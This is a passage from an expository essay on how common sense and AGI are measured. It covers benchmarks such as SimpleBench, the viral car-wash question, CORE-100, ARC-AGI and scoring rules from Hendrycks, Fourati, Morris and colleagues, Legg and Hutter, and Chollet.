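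Many of HellaSwag's texts are ungrammatical, and some of its questions have more than one reasonable answer. In *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Pavel Chizhov and colleagues hid the passage from the models and showed them only the four endings. More than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same, so the models usually weren't basing their choices on the situation the passage described.

In a 2023 survey, Davis reviewed 139 benchmarks of common sense. Of these, 102 consisted of text, and most of the others used images or video. He concluded that the benchmarks were often flawed and left many aspects of common sense untested, and that there was no reliable way to measure how much common sense AI systems had. Since then, the scores have mostly stopped being informative. Models do nearly as well as people on most of the older benchmarks, according to *BrainBench* (2026), a newer set of questions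 designed to be harder for models.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench was designed so that people without special training would still outscore the best models. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, covering space and time, social situations, and self-described trick questions. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. In one public example, somebody drops ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes. The question gives enough numbers for a small algebra problem and asks how many whole cubes are left in the pan. The answer is none, because they have melted.

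Nine people averaged 83.7%, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Models started far below that and have caught up:

| Model | Date of model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
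| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

The first four scores are from an older copy of SimpleBench's leaderboard, and Claude Fable 5's is from the introduction on a newer version of SimpleBench's site. The two from September are from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a web browser company's snapshot of the leaderboard. SimpleBench's own introduction no longer matches the leaderboard, since it still describes people as ahead of every model.

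Random guessing would score 16.7%, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance. Its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, did worse than chance, at 10.7%. A model that lacked the relevant knowledge would tend to guess, and would get about one in six questions right. To score lower than that, a model must be choosing particular wrong answers, like the result of the algebra problem about the ice cubes.

Models now match the average person on SimpleBench, but the human average is too uncertain to conclude that they have overtaken people. It comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions. Even if those 225 answers were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, and it is probably larger because so few people took the test. An early version of SimpleBench's site stated that English speakers, including smart high-school students, could score 90% or more.

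### Should I walk or drive?

In February 2026 a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and some gave several reasons. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes one model's answer that starting the car and finding a spot would take longer than walking.

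This is the same mistake as in the shed example, where the system fails to account for the key being inside. It is also a small version of the frame problem, because a good answer depends on recognizing that the car stays where it was when the person walks.

Opper, a company that provides access to AI models, asked 53 models the car wash question several times each, and only five answered correctly every time. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* also reports the answers of 10,000 people, of whom only 71.5% correctly said "drive". That was better than 48 of the models and about the same as GPT-5, which was right in 7 of 10 runs. In another Opper poll, 36 of the 49 models that answered chose walking.

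Opper's result suggests that the car wash mistake isn't a basic error, because more than a quarter of people made it too. Perhaps many of them were clicking through an online survey without reading carefully, and would have taken the car if they really wanted it washed. But the models also got the question only as text, so it isn't fair to compare their answers with what people would do in real life.

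### Changing one word

A correct answer to the car wash question is also limited evidence of common sense. A model might say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to say "drive" whenever it is asked whether to walk or drive. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by changing the question so that the car no longer has to be there. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the right answer is to walk.

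Li and colleagues' benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs, which differ by a word or a few words. In one pair, someone has to move a couch in one version and a lamp in the other, and only the couch rules out the easy option. The benchmark applies the idea behind Winograd's sentences to practical advice. It measures selectivity, which is the rate at which a model chooses the more laborious action when there is a reason to, minus the rate at which it does so when there is no reason to. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that always said "drive" would score 0.

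| | Chooses the laborious action when necessary | Chooses it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never followed the misleading cue, so its common sense would have looked perfect on a test with only the first kind of question. But it recommended the laborious action in 18% of the cases where that was pointless. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Pro was as selective as the human raters, and the other nine were less selective. The study doesn't include Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra.

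Li and colleagues also examined how seven models with downloadable weights reached their answers to the car wash question. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly each model preferred "walk" to "drive". For a trip to a coffee shop, the preference for walking should fade as the distance grows, and it did. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, because the car has to be there. But the preference for walking faded in much the same way, though it was lower throughout. The models treated the need for the car as one consideration to weigh against the short distance, when it should have settled the question. Six of the seven switched to "drive" only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh always answered "drive", but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

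### Common sense or attention?

It is unclear whether a trick question tests common sense or the ability to ignore a misleading cue. The models surely contain the knowledge that a car wash washes cars and that the car has to be there. Several experiments suggest that they have such knowledge but don't use it.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions, running each version 20 times. Without instructions, the model never gave the correct answer, "drive". When told to go through the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it said "drive" 85% of the time, even though these instructions don't mention cars. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the rate to only 30%. If the model had failed because it lacked a fact, one would expect the details to help more than the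 instructions.

This seems to meet the condition for excusing a mistake as a lapse in performance, since the error goes away when its cause is removed. But the fix is less reliable in long prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions got the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer correctly in all 100 runs. Inside long prompts like those a company might use in a real product, they worked in 6 of 20 runs with one prompt and in none with another. The model mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash in only 2 of those 6 runs, so some of the successes may have been luck.

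Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, make the strongest claim that models already have the relevant knowledge. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request also contains numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, refused for the right reason in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in less than 30%. Models did worse when requests contained more irrelevant numbers.

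Wu and colleagues chose these requests because a strong model had failed on them, so the scores don't measure how often such failures happen in everyday use. The breakdown of the failures is also doubtful, because each answer is supposed to get exactly one label, but the published rates for Claude Opus 4.7 imply labels for 111% of its answers.

To find out whether the models had the knowledge they seemed to lack, the researchers asked four of them again without the misleading request. More than 90% of the answers were correct. However, the researchers did this only for cases in which the model had pointed out the problem the first time and gone along with the request anyway, so it isn't surprising that the model knew about the problem. The experiment explains why models comply with requests they recognise as impossible, but it provides little evidence about the cases where they noticed nothing.

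Wu and colleagues also found that a general instruction to check first whether a task is feasible helped a lot. But the instruction might just make a model more cautious about every request, and SaliTrap wouldn't detect that because all its requests are impossible. An instruction tested by Li and colleagues made GPT-5.4 more cautious and raised its score by 9 points on questions with a hidden obstacle. On the paired questions, however, its selectivity, meaning its ability to tell when caution was needed, didn't improve at all.

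Attention seems to be a large part of the problem, at least for the car wash, but that doesn't mean the models have common sense. McCarthy's definition requires a program to draw the immediate consequences *automatically*, and a model that does so only after the right instructions doesn't meet it. Similarly, a person who knows that pans are hot but has to be reminded every time they cook doesn't have much common sense about pans. Whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it matters more to someone trying to fix the problem than to a user, who gets a wrong answer either way.

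### When everybody knows the question

A question that is widely discussed online soon ends up in training data, and some models can also look it up. When Opper asked the car wash question again with different answer options, Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered correctly, then described "the AI car wash test" and why models fail it. Its correct answer is very little evidence of how it would handle a question nobody had written about.

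SimpleBench keeps most of its questions private for this reason. That protects the exact wording, but companies can still train a model on many similar tricks. The improvement from 18% to 87% in two years may therefore come partly from models learning to expect a trick. This isn't necessarily cheating, since people also get better at riddles after seeing a few, and a habit of checking for a catch can be useful outside riddles.

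A better protection against memorized answers is to change the question so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. A model that has only learned to say "drive" will also recommend driving to the car wash when the errand is just to get a gift card, much as o3 kept saying that the surgeon was the boy's mother after the riddle had been removed from the question. Anyone can write a new pair of questions like this in a few minutes. The pair needn't be difficult, but the model must not have seen it before, and the answer must depend on the detail that changed.

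### Common sense in videos and pictures

Infants learn that objects still exist when out of sight long before they can talk about it, so a text-only test leaves out much of what people mean by common sense. IntPhys 2, which Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, uses short computer-generated videos of possible and impossible events. In an impossible one, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen comes down. The videos test whether a system expects objects to persist, keep their shape and colour, move along continuous paths, and not pass through one another.

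Psychologists test what babies expect by measuring how long they look at an event, since babies look longer at events that surprise them. Researchers adapted this method to test models on videos, either by asking a model whether what it saw was possible or by measuring how badly the video matched its predictions. People were almost always right, while most of the models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. On this test, those models lacked the default assumption that solves the frame problem, which is that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

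BabyVision, from January 2026, has 388 questions about pictures, with tasks such as spotting the odd shape out, following one line through a tangle or working out how blocks are stacked. Adults scored 94.1% on average. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, which was lower than six-year-olds scored. The same model also had the best score on SimpleBench around that time, 76.4%, so a model can do well on everyday questions in words and still do poorly on easy questions about pictures.

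Whether following a line through a tangle takes common sense is debatable, because it needs only good eyesight and some patience, with no knowledge of people or events. The question doesn't matter to someone who thinks an AGI mustn't make basic errors, since almost every adult can do the task. IntPhys 2 is closer to common sense as McCarthy or Davis and Marcus would understand it. These scores are older than Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, and models caught up quickly on SimpleBench, so the scores are weak evidence about what the newest models can see.

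### Whose common sense?

Every human baseline in these tests assumes that there is a right answer and that people mostly agree on it. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested this assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They collected 4,407 claims from sources such as AI databases of common sense, proverbs and political campaigns. They then had 2,046 people rate claims by saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. A claim is fully common sense only if people agree with it and know that others do too.

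Agreement was highest on plainly worded factual claims about the physical world and much lower on other kinds of claim, including many that people would call common sense. Whiting and Watts found that a large share of people agreed on only a small fraction of the claims, and that only small groups agreed on many of them. How much common sense people had by this measure depended little on their age or gender, but it did depend on how well they read other people's feelings.

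Disagreement among people makes a human baseline harder to interpret. Suppose that on every question in a test, 80% of people choose the official answer and the other 20% hold a different but defensible view. The human average will be 80%. A model that has learned which answer is most popular will score 100%, higher than nearly any person, although it knows nothing that people don't. A score above the human baseline may therefore mean only that the model is more conventional than individual people are. It also isn't clear that choosing an answer favored by a fifth of people is an error, let alone a basic one.

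Test makers can avoid this by keeping only the questions that people agree on. Li and colleagues required at least four out of five raters to choose the same action, along with other conditions, and kept 100 of 141 candidates. But as they point out, this raises the human score, because they used the same ratings to choose the questions and to measure the baseline. It would be better to use a different group of people for each. The baseline also depends heavily on whether people are paying attention, as Opper's 71.5% and the 96% of Li and colleagues' raters show.

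Disagreement about what counts as common sense is less of a problem than it might seem for the requirement that an AGI make no basic errors. The mistakes critics usually point to, about locked sheds, melted ice cubes and cars left at home, concern the physical world, where people agree most. It would be much harder to list basic errors about manners, money or raising children, because many competent adults would share the views that a critic might call unintelligent in a machine.

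## Turning uneven abilities into one verdict

Even if people agreed on a list of basic errors, they would still have to decide how much those errors count against a system that is excellent at other things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, enough for a gold medal. It also notes that the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. A system with both results would look impressive if judged by the average of its abilities but poor if judged by the weakest.

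Compensability is how far a scoring rule lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Averaging allows a lot of compensation, while a rule based on the capability floor, the level a system reaches in every ability considered, allows none.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, 2025) is the best-known attempt to score AGI as a percentage. It compares AI with a well-educated adult and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

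Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests like these for machines and gave each of ten broad abilities 10 points:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
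| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
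| Total | | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. Its summary listed 5 points for working memory, but the parts (2 for text, 1 for images and 1 for combining the senses) add up to 4. Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives 57%. In August 2026 the site still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the scores are little help in judging what Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra can do.

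### What a lack of common sense costs

Common sense is worth 2 points out of 100, as part of general knowledge. Keeping a beat and judging simple musical patterns are worth 1 point each, so together they count as much as common sense. A model that can't see loses at least 14 points, 10 for vision itself and 4 for the part of working memory that depends on vision. The imaginary theorem prover that gave bad advice about the shed could have no common sense and still score 98%.

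That may understate the effect, since someone without common sense would probably also do badly at planning or at understanding a story. But GPT-4 already gets both points for common sense. GPT-4o, a later model, did barely better than chance on SimpleBench's everyday questions, so full marks for common sense evidently don't rule out basic errors. An ability's weight matters less if the test is too easy to reveal weaknesses in it.

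Avoiding hallucinations is worth 4 points, and neither model gets any. One question asks for the key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, and that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated much less often. Khoja also co-wrote the definition.

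Officially, only a score of 100% signifies AGI, and an average can reach 100% only if every part of it does. Strong abilities can therefore make up for weak ones only in scores below 100%, which matters for interpreting those scores and for anyone who sets the bar lower. Khoja and Hiscott forecast when a model will exceed 95%. A model could do that with no points for avoiding hallucinations, since it could still score 96%.

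Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its worst parts. This comparison supports requiring a minimum score for each ability, but their formula averages the scores. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage and be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

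### From the average to the weakest ability

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average and replaces it with a family of means, from lenient to strict. To calculate one, raise each score to the power p, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/p:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. Lowering p gives low scores more influence, and as p approaches negative infinity the result approaches the lowest score. The third column below shows the result for a system with two abilities, one at 100% and the other at 25%.

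| p | Kind of mean | Scores of 100% and 25% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average | 62.5% | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | | 56% | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | Geometric | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | Harmonic | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| From −1 to 1 | Area under the curve | 50% | 7% | 24% |

Fourati worked from the uncorrected scores, so GPT-5's average is 58% here. The area under the curve is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. Fourati prefers it because the ordinary average hides severe weaknesses, and the harmonic mean is close to zero for any system with one ability near zero.

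### A millionth in place of zero

GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean should be exactly zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with 10^−6, or one millionth. With the scores written as fractions of 1, the calculation for GPT-5 is:

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 9.1 × 10^−9

The tenth root of this is 0.157, which matches the published 16%. (The paper's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale the same replacement would give only 10%.)

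Nothing about GPT-5 determines that one millionth should replace the zero. Using 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39%. Fourati suggests thinking of the replacement as the smallest competence a test can detect. But Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of 10, so that would be 10%, which gives a geometric mean of 50%. The area under the curve also rises, from 24% to about 36%, if 1% replaces the zero. Fourati supports the 24% by mentioning that it is fairly close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but this seems like weak evidence when an arbitrary constant can move the figure by 12 points.

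The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Fourati imagines a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for long-term memory storage. Its average would be only 3 points higher, at 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. Raising auditory processing from 60% to 90% instead would add the same 3 points to the average and leave the geometric mean at 16%. Unlike an average, a strict mean rises mainly when the worst ability improves.

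### A low score on a hard test

Fourati also applied these means to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an area under the curve of 67%. The choice of mean can change which of two models comes out ahead. On these benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%) but a lower harmonic mean (10.8% to 16.8%).

GPT-5.1's harmonic mean is low partly because it scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, where Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. That might well be a basic weakness. But its 1.0% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems that hardly any adult could solve, lowers the mean the most. A strict mean penalises every low score, however hard the task is for people. People who think an AGI mustn't make basic errors are worried only about tasks that people find easy, so a scoring rule that reflects their view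 has to compare the system with people on each task.

### The jaggedness index

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a measure that does make this comparison. They call a model jagged if its strengths and weaknesses are distributed differently from those of people. Individual people also have uneven abilities, so the measure compares the model with a group of people.

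The jaggedness index is calculated from a model's z-score on each task, which is the model's score minus the human average, divided by the human standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). A model that does as well as the average person gets a z-score of 0, and a model one standard deviation below gets −1. The z-scores are capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extraordinary talent doesn't dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of the model's capped z-scores across the tasks.

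Their worked example has only two tasks, a mathematics contest called AIME 2025 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but much more at the puzzles, so its index fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are far too few to tell whether Gemini as a whole became less jagged.

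A system that does equally badly at everything, such as one that scores two standard deviations below people on every task, has an index of 0, the best possible score. The index therefore has to be read together with the capability floor. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both, and say that the floor determines a system's level of AGI.

A system that made no mistakes on either test, however, might not count as smooth. Full marks would give it a z-score of 2.50 on the mathematics contest but only 1.57 on the puzzles, because the average person already gets most of the puzzles right. Its index would therefore be 0.47.

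The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics scores are relative to contestants who had qualified for a difficult competition. Compared with ordinary adults, both Gemini models would probably have reached the cap of 3, and their indices would have been about 2.0 and 1.3.

The index does penalize basic errors heavily, unlike an average of percentages. Suppose people average 98% on some easy test, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A model that scores 92% is three standard deviations below them. A 6% shortfall in something like common sense would lower Hendrycks and colleagues' total by about a tenth of a point. But because of the cap, a model that scored 0% on the easy test would do no worse on the index than the one that scored 92%.

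### A deaf adult and a driving test

Examples like amnesia show the case for a floor, but a strict floor would also imply that a deaf adult lacks general intelligence, which few people would accept. If this person gets zero for auditory processing and full marks for the other nine abilities, their average is 90%, their geometric mean is 25% (with a millionth in place of zero), and their minimum is 0%.

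Hearing is plausibly less essential than memory or reasoning, but then the rule needs different standards for different abilities, and neither an equal-weight average nor a minimum provides them. Britain's driving test is a better model. A learner can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but a single serious fault, such as driving through a red light, means failure. An AGI test could average most abilities and set a separate minimum for the few that a system can't do without. Its designers would have to justify each ability they included in that group, which seems better than settling the matter by choosing an exponent.

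Such a rule would also fit Marcus's and Hassabis's requirement better than taking the minimum across all abilities, because someone can object to trivial mistakes in logic without caring whether the system can keep a beat.

### How far abilities depend on one another

Fourati's main argument for strictness is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs lasting storage, so a serious gap in one ability should hold back the whole system. Fourati adds that people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others.

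We can't infer from that pattern among people whether a machine's weakest ability limits the rest. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for long-term storage. Where one ability does limit another, the second ability's score should already be lower. Khoja and Hiscott report that on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, the top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the puzzles as text rather than as pictures. A model that sees poorly loses points for reasoning as well as for vision, and a strict mean would penalise the same weakness again.

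Fourati could answer that short tests of separate abilities don't show how those abilities work together. A model without lasting memory can solve a calculus problem in one sitting but may be hopeless at a month-long project. This seems right, but it is a reason to test systems on such projects, because no formula for combining ten short tests can show how well a system would do on a long project.

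### Who picks the list

The list of abilities matters as much as the rule for combining them. A 2009 version of the CHC theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and defined their ten from the rest. They did this to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half of the weight in its score for generality. A system that was perfect at every mental task but had no body would get 100% from Hendrycks and colleagues and 50% under this second score.

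Dividing the same abilities differently can also change the result. The 2009 list counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Separating them makes sense, because a model can recall facts from its training without being able to store new ones. But if they were combined, GPT-5 would get 20% for the combined ability, and none of its nine abilities would be at zero. With the same answers, its average would rise only from 58% to 62%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%.

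Finer divisions have the opposite effect. GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, losing 2 points for induction and 1 for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback). Fourati recalculated this score as a geometric mean of the ability's five parts, and the zero for adaptation brought it down from 70% to 19%, or to 5% without the weights. The stricter the rule, the more it matters how finely the list is divided. An extreme case is the European catalogue of about 14,000 professional skills that Morris and colleagues mention. Almost any system or person would score zero on at least one of those skills.

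A list taken from psychology has one clear advantage. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the theory existed before the argument about AGI, and a company can't pass by dropping the abilities its model lacks. But the evidence for the theory is about how abilities group together in people. It doesn't show that each should count for 10%, or that a particular test works for machines. The total score also measures coverage of the ten abilities, so a high score doesn't show that a system can cope with conditions unlike those of the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues do advise examiners to reword questions to catch models that have memorized the answers.

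### When tools fill the gap

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds for a system's weaknesses, which they call "capability contortions", create a false impression of generality. For example, a company can keep weeks of conversation in a model's working memory because the model has no lasting memory, or let it search the web because it misremembers facts. But very long records take a lot of computation to process and can overload the model's attention, and a search engine retrieves facts without helping the model learn from experience.

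But people use notebooks and calculators too, and we still consider an accountant competent if they use a spreadsheet. Hendrycks and colleagues also define their abilities mostly by tasks, such as naming someone the user introduced yesterday. A model could pass that test with a harness that saved notes and showed them to it the next day. It would be odd to reject the answer because the name came from a file, when an examiner would accept it from a model that had changed its internal settings.

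Whether the workaround is good enough depends on the task. A file of notes can hold a name or a grocery list, but it may be much less useful for a skill that takes practice, or for a correction that applies to situations nobody thought to write down. Researchers could check this by testing the model with and without its notes on tasks that last for weeks. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest measuring both the model alone and the complete system, and comparing the measured profile with what users experience.

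## Definitions based on learning new skills

A note in a file may stop a system from repeating one mistake without helping it avoid the next. Some researchers think the underlying problem is weak learning, which causes the basic errors. On this view, a model tells someone to unlock a shed with a key that is inside it because nothing in its training was close enough to that situation, and it can't work out unfamiliar situations for itself. Training it on a thousand questions about locked sheds would fix that error, but the model would make another in the next unfamiliar situation.

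ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, objects to calling models "jagged" for a similar reason. It argues that models can automate a kind of work only if they know a lot about it and their answers can be checked exactly, so their strengths reflect what companies have trained them on. It also says human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a subject. That seems overstated, since a plumber reasons much better about a leak than a pianist does. But people do cope with many situations nobody prepared them for.

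### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In their 2007 definition, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter imagine an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn them from what happens. Its intelligence is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

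Suppose there are only three environments, with invented complexities of 3, 6 and 10 bits:

| Environment | Weight | System A's reward | System B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Harder (6 bits) | 1/64 | 1 | 0 |
| Hardest (10 bits) | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.017 | 0.125 |

System A masters both of the harder environments, yet System B scores more than seven times as high because it can do the simple one. Failing in a simple environment lowers the score more than failing in any single complex one. Complex environments can still matter as a group, since eight environments of 6 bits together weigh as much as one of 3 bits.

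This weighting heavily penalizes basic errors only when a short program can simulate the environment in which they occur. A program that multiplies nine-digit numbers is a few lines long, while one that simulates a shed, a key, a ladder and the person who wants it would be enormous. An extra 100 bits of program length divides an environment's weight by about 10^30. The shed mistake would therefore barely lower a system's score, and an adult who can't multiply nine-digit numbers would lose far more.

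Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI, Hutter's mathematically ideal agent, can score close to the minimum if the machine used to measure it differs from the one used to define it.

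### Chollet's definition

Under universal intelligence, an agent that learns a game in ten minutes scores the same as one whose programmer built in the winning strategy, provided they earn the same reward. François Chollet made a related objection in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

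Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Leaving out some details, a task on which the system becomes skilled contributes

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

with all three quantities in bits of information. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 60, and both start with 20 bits of relevant knowledge. The one that needs 10 bits of experience gets 60/30, or 2. The one that needs 580 bits gets 60/600, or 0.1. The full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity too, so it is also impossible to compute exactly.

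A fair comparison between a machine and a person has to specify what the person already knows. Chollet took his list of this prior knowledge from developmental psychologists, who think that some "core knowledge" is innate or appears very early in life. It includes knowing that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, that small collections can be counted, and that shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. A test that assumes only this knowledge does not favour people who have read or travelled more. It also leaves out nearly everything that people learn about car washes, frying pans and door keys, so a system could be highly intelligent under this definition and know none of it.

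Computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. In 2025 he proposed that an AGI would be an artificial scientist, able to form, test and revise hypotheses. Few adults are scientists, so this is a higher standard than ordinary human ability. It also allows for more mistakes than most definitions do, because scientists are expected to have wrong ideas and find out that they are wrong.

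### Puzzles made of coloured squares

Chollet released the first version of his benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every area enclosed by green cells with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

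People find these puzzles easy. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and each puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds on average. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by trying enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written steps. Language models became much larger over the next four years but still did badly. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made rapid progress by reasoning at length before they answered. The best models now score 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores up to November 2026.

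ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning, so a puzzle takes people about five minutes. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%. GPT-6.2, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, has scored 95.8% in ARC Prize's own testing. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so Chen's result didn't require a large data centre. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an openly available model and four modest graphics cards.

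By then ARC Prize had begun to doubt that the puzzles were still unfamiliar to the models. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Developers can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over. If these puzzles densely cover the range of puzzles in the test, the model hardly needs to learn anything new during the test, even if no test puzzle appeared in its training data.

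### Games without instructions

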